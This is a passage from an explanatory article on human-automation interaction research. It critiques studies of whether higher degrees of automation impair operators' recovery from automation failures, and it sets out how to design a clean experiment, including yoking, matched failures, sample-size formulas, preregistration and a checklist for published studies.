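where Φ(2) is the share of a normal curve that lies below 2. So the most favourable result possible would make "no effect" three times as well supported as "some effect", which is usually considered weak evidence.

Jamieson and Skraaning worry that Bayesian results depend on subjective assumptions. The result here does, but only slightly. Assuming smaller effects (a prior scale of 0.5) lowers the Bayes factor to 2.3, and assuming larger ones (a scale of 1) raises it to 3.9.

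### Order, surprise and the missing routine measure

The later critic who accepted the valve failure also questioned the order of the conditions. A crew that has dealt with one stuck valve will hardly be surprised by another. Jamieson and Skraaning randomised the order separately for each crew, which is a legitimate way to prevent systematic bias. But four conditions have 24 possible orders, and eight crews can use at most eight of them, so some imbalance is likely. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that a more systematic scheme would have been good practice.

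Jamieson and Skraaning add that the crews did not simply learn the answer. Some never discovered that they should close the block valve, and others found the solution in one scenario but applied it late in the next. This suggests that repetition did not make the task trivial, but the later failures were still no longer a surprise. Each crew completed four scenarios and had already met a stuck valve before three of them. That leaves only eight first encounters, or about two for each degree of automation. If the lumberjack effect is strongest at the first failure, as Wickens argues, the experiment had almost no data on the failures most likely to show it.

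The last objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge this in the 2019 paper, although a table they published the year before lists a zero for routine performance in what appears to be the same experiment. They may have since reclassified the same scores as failure performance. Without a routine measure, the experiment can't test the whole trade-off, but it can still test the separate prediction that more automation worsens recovery.

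The null result makes a very large effect unlikely for one conspicuous type of failure, in trained crews that had mostly seen it before. A moderate effect on recovery is still possible, and the result provides almost no evidence about how professionals respond to a first or silent failure.

### Older studies with non-students

Both sides also cite three older experiments, which have problems too. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) tested six military personnel on a task outside their expertise, routing uncrewed aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) tested only three people at each level of automation, on an imagined future military task. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts.

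| Experiment | Trend when the aid was unreliable or demands were high | p |
|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | Slower with more automation when it was unreliable | .16 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Worse with high automation, especially with frequent replanning | .07 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Worse with an unreliable aid than by hand | .14 |

Jamieson and Skraaning count these experiments as failures to find the effect, while their critic points out that all three trends are in the predicted direction. Cummings and Mitchell had only three people per group, so the true difference would have had to be about three standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their non-significant result is therefore practically uninformative. The only experiment in the meta-analysis in which more automation made routine performance worse, by Calhoun and colleagues, has the same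 weakness, with just six participants.

Combining the three p-values, assuming they are two-tailed, gives about .007. This is not strong support for the lumberjack effect, because the critic picked these trends to defend the effect, and experiments usually offer several measures to pick from. Also, the participants in two of the three experiments were not doing their own jobs.

The experiment with the controllers is the most relevant of the three, but its design has two flaws. The unreliable aid always came last, so fatigue or practice could have changed the result. The experiment also compared having an aid with having none, rather than a lower degree of automation with a higher one. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better with it than without it (p = .01), yet the meta-analysis scores this experiment as zero on routine performance.

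The clearest sign that professionals are also affected comes from Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, in which wrong commands harmed airline pilots' performance more than wrong status information did. The difference in display content may explain that gap, but the result makes it hard to argue that training and realism remove the problem.

Wickens and colleagues also point to aviation accident reports, which often mention lost awareness. These reports show that experienced pilots lose track of automation, sometimes with fatal results. They can't show how the risk changes with the degree of automation, because investigators don't write reports on flights where pilots recovered or where the same automation caused no trouble.

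### Newer studies with professionals

Professional pilots benefit from automation in routine use. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) compared two checklists for handling aircraft faults. Six airline pilots used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist and moved the switches themselves. Another six used a version that moved many of the switches for them, although the pilots still had to start the automation and confirm the most serious steps.

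The automated checklist reduced completion time by 31% for an electrical fault and by 42% for a hydraulic one. Workload and situation awareness did not change significantly. These results count as routine performance because the automation worked correctly, even though the aircraft had faults. Linskens and colleagues did not study complacency or loss of skill.

Part of the time saved may have come from the display. The automated checklist hid the steps it carried out, removed steps that no longer applied and calculated the landing distance. An ordinary checklist could do the last two and still leave every switch to the pilot. The pilots who used the ordinary checklist also had more experience, averaging 10,150 flight hours compared with 6,800 for those who used the automated one. The pilots said the automated version gave too little feedback about what it was doing, which could become a serious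 problem if it made a mistake.

Skraaning's team has begun a series of experiments on systemic failures in a simulator of a small modular reactor, scheduled to run to 2026. In the planned scenarios, automation may hide a fault in the plant, continue towards its goal without detecting the fault, or work against another automatic system. These scenarios are closer to the silent failures that could not be tested with the stuck valve. To measure the effect of the degree of automation, though, the researchers would have to present the same failure with at least two degrees. They are testing operators one at a time, which makes each person an independent observation but removes the colleagues who might notice what one operator misses.

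## How would a clean manipulation be built?

A clean experiment presents the same failure to groups who see the same screen and have the same other duties, but differ in how much the machine does for them. The air traffic task Griffiths and colleagues used is a good basis for one. Students can learn it in about an hour, and the researchers control every aircraft, so they can repeat a missed conflict exactly.

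### One function changes hands

The experimenter first chooses a single function to move from the person to the machine. A suitable one is selecting the resolution, which means deciding which instruction will separate two aircraft.

| Function | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the conflict and colours the pair | Software | Software |
| Lists three instructions that would resolve it | Software | Software |
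| Selects one | Person | Software |
| Sends it | Software | Software |
| Resolves any conflict the software misses | Person | Person |

The alternative is to compare two complete products, such as a highlighting aid and a resolving aid. This suits an air traffic service that has to buy one of them, and the larger contrast probably produces a larger effect. But the products differ in several functions at once, so no statistical test on the two groups can show which function mattered. That would require another group using an intermediate aid.

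Moving one function also frees less time. The original task had a conflict every three minutes, so if choosing an instruction takes 15 seconds, choosing takes up only 8% of the session. The specimen experiment therefore needs busier traffic. With one conflict a minute, choosing takes up a quarter of the session, and handing it to the software makes a noticeable difference.

### The same screen at the same moment

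Both groups see every aircraft's altitude, speed and projected path throughout. When the software finds a conflict, both groups see the coloured pair and the three instructions. After the person or the software has chosen, the software marks the instruction it recommends and sends the chosen one. Both groups therefore see the recommendation, but too late for it to influence the person's choice.

Marking the preferred instruction from the start would be closer to how real aids work, but people could then click it without thinking, and the software would in effect be selecting for both groups. If they did, the log would show almost complete agreement with the software and choices made within a second or two.

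Software can choose instantly, which would clear coloured pairs from one group's map sooner and change how much an uncoloured pair stands out. Researchers prevent this by yoking each person whose software selects to a partner who makes the selections themselves, so that the software waits as long as the partner took. Studies of automation that responds to brain activity also use yoking. One group receives the switches between manual and automatic control that another group's brain activity triggered.

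A drawback of yoking is that the partner chooses when ready, but the yoked person receives the choice at the partner's time, whether ready or not. A fixed delay of 15 seconds would be simpler, but people could learn to look away until it ended. If the delays affect recovery, the miss rate in the yoked group will vary with the delays people received.

### The same failure

Both versions of the automation should miss the same pair of aircraft at the same minute. Equal reliability percentages are not enough. For example, in the mine-detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, both versions of an aid were right on 83% of trials.

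| Errors per 100 trials | Mines missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Version with few false alarms | 11 | 6 |
| Version with many false alarms | 5 | 12 |

The experiment deliberately varied the balance between misses and false alarms. In a comparison of degrees of automation, the same imbalance would be a confound, because one group would mostly have to find cases the automation missed and the other would mostly have to reject false warnings. A clean manipulation therefore matches misses and false alarms separately across groups and places them on the same cases.

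A silent miss works well as the main failure because it can happen in both versions. The software doesn't colour, list or send anything, so the person has to find the pair and resolve the conflict by hand. Near-misses should stay in the traffic because false alarms on them can show whether one group is acting on weaker evidence.

The main alternative is to have the aid give wrong advice, which may be the more worrying error in an aid that selects. But people who select the instruction themselves can pick a different one, while people whose software selects it have to notice the error and reverse an instruction that has already gone out. Researchers can't equalise this difference because it is part of the automation. They could still include a wrong instruction as a secondary test after the main failure.

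The timing of the failure matters too. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), some participants did three flight tasks at once and others did a simple vigilance task. In both groups, more people caught a single failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who did only one of the flight tasks, engine monitoring, caught it equally well at both times.

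The specimen experiment lasts 50 minutes, and the first miss comes after 40. That gives the automation time to affect how people work. Varying the time of that miss from person to person would make the result more general, but it would add noise, and the spread of times would have to be the same in every group.

### The same beliefs about the aid

People may expect fewer misses from software that is allowed to select. Bowden and colleagues found that such expectations alone can change how well people detect a miss.

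Dafoe and colleagues tested remedies in a survey of 3,080 Americans, using their example of a country described as a democracy. Asking respondents to consider the situation in the abstract did little to stop them from inferring other things about the country. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others.

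A story in which chance decided the type of government worked best. The country stayed a democracy if its president survived an assassination attempt and became a dictatorship if the president died. Respondents then had less reason to infer anything else about the country from its type of government.

Researchers can use both of the more successful remedies in the automation experiment. They can tell everyone that the same software finds the conflicts in every version and that it occasionally misses one. They can then assign the versions by a visible random draw, and they should state its odds. In an experiment on childcare places, Dafoe and colleagues found that a lottery reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not remove them, possibly because winners and losers drew different conclusions about how many places there were.

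Researchers can check whether this worked with a placebo test, which tests for a difference where there should be none. Before the session, they ask participants in each group how many of the next hundred conflicts the software will miss. The groups have the same detection software and have not used it yet, so their answers should be similar. A difference would mean the description of the aid had changed their expectations.

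Answers to the same question after the session are harder to interpret, because automation may affect which errors people notice. People can also be slow to recognise a loss of reliability. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, people whose aid began at 90% reliability needed a larger loss than people in the comparison condition before they reported a failure, and the difference remained after 100 trials. The software log is therefore the right evidence that actual reliability matched.

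### Free time and filled time

Some differences between conditions can't be removed without removing the automation. When software makes the selection, participants spend no time choosing, get no practice at it and have less reason to study the options. Researchers can, however, control what participants do with the time they save.

An optional second task may not use up the capacity that automation frees. Bowden and colleagues found that automation lowered workload, but participants did not use the spare capacity to do better on their other tasks. The extra task therefore has to require a response. For example, pilots' routine requests could appear beside the map, and participants would have to answer each one within ten seconds.

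The specimen experiment has three groups, and all of them answer some requests:

| Group | Who selects | Requests from pilots |
|---|---|---|
| A | Person | Basic number |
| B | Software | Basic number |
| C | Software | Basic number, plus extra ones while the yoked partner was choosing |

The difference in miss rate between B and A is the total effect of letting the software select when the time saved is left free. In C, a different kind of work fills that time, so the difference between C and A approximates the direct effect. A study should report both differences.

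A smaller experiment could run two groups at one fixed workload, but the result may hold only at that workload. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that when monitoring was people's only task, they detected automation failures very efficiently whether the aid's reliability was constant or variable. When they had other tasks as well, after about 20 minutes people whose aid had constant reliability were much worse at detecting failures than people whose aid had variable reliability. An experiment with too little other work could therefore miss an effect that appears in a busier job.

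The most complete option is to cross the two factors by adding a fourth group, who select for themselves and also get the extra requests. This design tests whether the effect of automation depends on the amount of other work, but it needs many more participants.

If the extra requests are too demanding, group C will rate its workload higher than group A does and answer the basic requests more slowly. Some of C's misses may then come from looking at requests instead of the map. If the extra requests are too easy, C's workload will stay close to B's, and the two estimates will be similar only because the workload barely changed.

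### Practice and order

Everyone completes the same half-hour of manual control before using the aid. Alternatively, each person could train until they resolve, say, nine conflicts out of ten. That makes skill more equal, but slower learners then start the main session with more practice and possibly more fatigue. With either method, a difference between the groups on a manual test before the main session would indicate a problem.

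Recovery requires entering an instruction by hand, which nobody does while the aid is working. Group A therefore practices choosing but not the whole manual procedure. At the end of the session, an alarm can signal one more conflict, which everyone resolves by hand. If the groups resolve it equally well but differed on the conflict the aid silently missed, the difficulty was probably in noticing the missed conflict.

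Separate groups are necessary for the main result because nobody can experience a first failure twice. For routine performance, researchers could test everyone with both versions and counterbalance the order. This takes fewer people, but averaging over both orders can hide a problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people with and without an aid that pointed out possible undersea threats.

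| False-alarm rate | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 87.1% | 77.1% |
| Without the aid | 79.5% | 80.8% |

Averaged over the two sessions, false alarms were about 2 points higher with the aid, but a Bayes factor of 5.14 favoured no difference. False alarms were 7.6 points higher with the aid in the first session and 3.7 points lower with it in the second, though the evidence for each difference was weak. If the pattern is real, the aid's effect may depend on when people use it, or the people who started with the aid may have been more prone to false alarms. A design with only two orders, aid first or aid second, cannot separate these explanations.

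### One scale for routine and failure performance

The researchers should use the same measure, such as the percentage of conflicts that end before the aircraft come too close, for both the conflicts that the software handled and those it missed. They can then calculate the reliability above which the higher degree of automation is better overall, as in the earlier table of joint scores.

Scores designed separately for each half may be more sensitive, but they make automation's benefit hard to compare with its harm. A shared percentage can hit a ceiling. If both groups resolve every conflict that the software finds, automation will seem to have no routine benefit even if it saves a lot of time. The researchers should also measure how long each conflict takes to resolve, starting when both aircraft are in the sector.

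Survival analysis can include people who never resolve the missed conflict and so have no response time. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Here, a conflict would count as "not yet resolved" up to the moment the aircraft come too close.

### How many people?

With one failure per person, the main outcome is whether each person misses it. The number of people needed in each group to tell a miss rate p₁ from a miss rate p₂ is

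n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 sets 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For miss rates of 30% and 45%, n is about 163.

| Aim | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 30% from 45% with two groups | 163 | 326 |
| Estimate the effect with free time and with filled time, using three groups | 163 | 489 |
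| Detect an interaction of 15 points with four groups | 326 | 1,304 |
| Detect an interaction of 7.5 points with four groups | 1,304 | 5,216 |

An interaction of 15 points means that automation raises the miss rate by 15 points more at one workload than at the other. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why the last two totals are so large. With the same total sample, the standard error is twice as large for an interaction as for a main effect. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as many people, and one that is half as large needs sixteen times as many.

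The statistics blog Data Colada reaches the same fourfold figure for experiments that test whether an effect disappears under a new condition. If 100 people were enough to show the effect, showing that it disappears takes 400. Keeping the original group size and adding two groups reduces the power from 80% to 51%, and keeping the original total reduces it further. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found that a trial with 80% power for its overall effect had only 29% power for an interaction of the same size.

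Researchers sometimes avoid the larger sample by testing each condition separately. They might find a significant effect of automation with free time but not with filled time, and conclude that idleness caused it. But these separate tests don't test whether the two effects differ. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues, between 7% and 64% of trials found a significant effect in only one of two subgroups, depending on the design.

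The three-group design avoids the interaction because B and C use the same aid and can be compared directly, though that comparison may still need a large sample. If filling the time removes half of a 15-point effect, the miss rate falls from 45% to 37.5%, and detecting that change takes about 676 people per group. With 163 per group, researchers should report both estimates with confidence intervals and not expect to prove that they differ.

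A small study that happens to find a significant interaction would also mislead by overestimating its size. With 10% power, which is typical for an interaction half as large as a well-measured main effect, significant estimates are on average more than three times too large. Power calculations also depend on the shape of interaction the researchers expect. An effect that reverses is much easier to detect than one that only shrinks, so *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* describes 12 types of interaction.

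### One surprise or many failures

Each person provides little data in a single-failure experiment, so it is tempting to use more failures. The saving is smaller than it seems, because a person who misses one conflict is more likely to miss another. With m failures per person and a correlation ρ between them, the required number of people is multiplied by

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, about 63% of the variation in whether students resolved missed conflicts was within the same person, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.37. This value is only a guide, because the 63% comes from a model of odds. With six failures per person instead of one, the formula gives 0.475, which reduces the required sample only by about half, from 163 people per group to about 78.

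Averaging over six failures also changes the question, because most of the responses come from people who have already seen the aid fail. That suits a study of equipment with known weaknesses, but a single failure is a better model of a rare fault in equipment that usually works.

The specimen experiment can cover both if it keeps 163 people per group. The software handles the first 40 conflicts correctly, misses the next one, and then misses three of the remaining nine. Responses to the first miss provide the main result, and responses to the other three show how quickly any difference between the groups fades. The software is 92% reliable overall, but everyone encounters the first miss after a perfect record.

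### Checking the manipulation and measuring awareness

The software log shows who selected each instruction, and workload ratings show whether the extra requests filled the freed time. Participants can also estimate how many of the choices were theirs, but asking before the session ends might make them suspicious. The main analysis should keep everyone, including people who fail a check. If bored people fail more often and one version bores more people, dropping those who fail would remove different kinds of people from each group.

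Situation awareness needs to be measured separately from performance when the automation fails. Some of the scores in the 2014 meta-analysis were based on that performance. Sethumadhavan's dissertation measured the two separately, by testing awareness of aircraft attributes and timing collision detection.

In the specimen experiment, the task pauses after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the map disappears. People answer questions about ordinary traffic, such as which aircraft is highest and which two will pass closest. The pauses all come before the first miss, so the failure can't affect the answers. Experimenters could instead leave the map visible and time the answers. That interrupts the task less, but it also measures how quickly people find information they don't already know.

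The pauses may make people more alert. Griffiths and colleagues left out awareness questions partly to avoid interrupting participants. Giving the pauses to a random half of each group would test whether they change the miss rate, but could detect only a large change.

### Preregistration and evidence for no effect

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. The plan would name the miss rate at the first failure as the main outcome and B minus A as the main comparison. It would also state the sample size, the reasons for excluding participants, and how to treat those who never respond. Without such a plan, a researcher who tries five independent outcomes has a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if automation has no effect.

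The plan should also specify what would count as evidence for no effect. One option is an equivalence test, in which the researchers state the smallest difference that would matter in practice and check whether the 90% confidence interval excludes differences that large in either direction. If both miss rates are really 30%, about 160 people per group give an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 15 percentage points. The same chance of ruling out a difference of 10 points requires about 360 per group.

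A Bayes factor is another option. With 163 people per group and identical average response times, it would favour no effect by about 8 to 1, under the same default assumption that gave at most 3 to 1 for eight nuclear crews. The equivalence test is probably more useful to a designer because it shows what size of effect the data rule out.

### A checklist for published studies

1. Which function moved from the person to the machine, and did any others move with it?
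2. When the aid failed, could both groups see the same raw data and recommendations?
3. Did both aids make the same misses and the same false alarms, on the same cases and at the same point in the session?
4. Did both groups expect the same reliability before they started?
5. Apart from the work that the automation removed, did both groups have the same duties and practice?
6. Does the main result concern the first failure or an average over several?
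7. Does the study score routine and failure performance separately, on a scale that allows comparison?
8. Does the awareness measure leave out the response to the failure?
9. Is the sample large enough for the claim, especially if the claim is about an interaction?
10. If the study found no effect, how large an effect do its data rule out?
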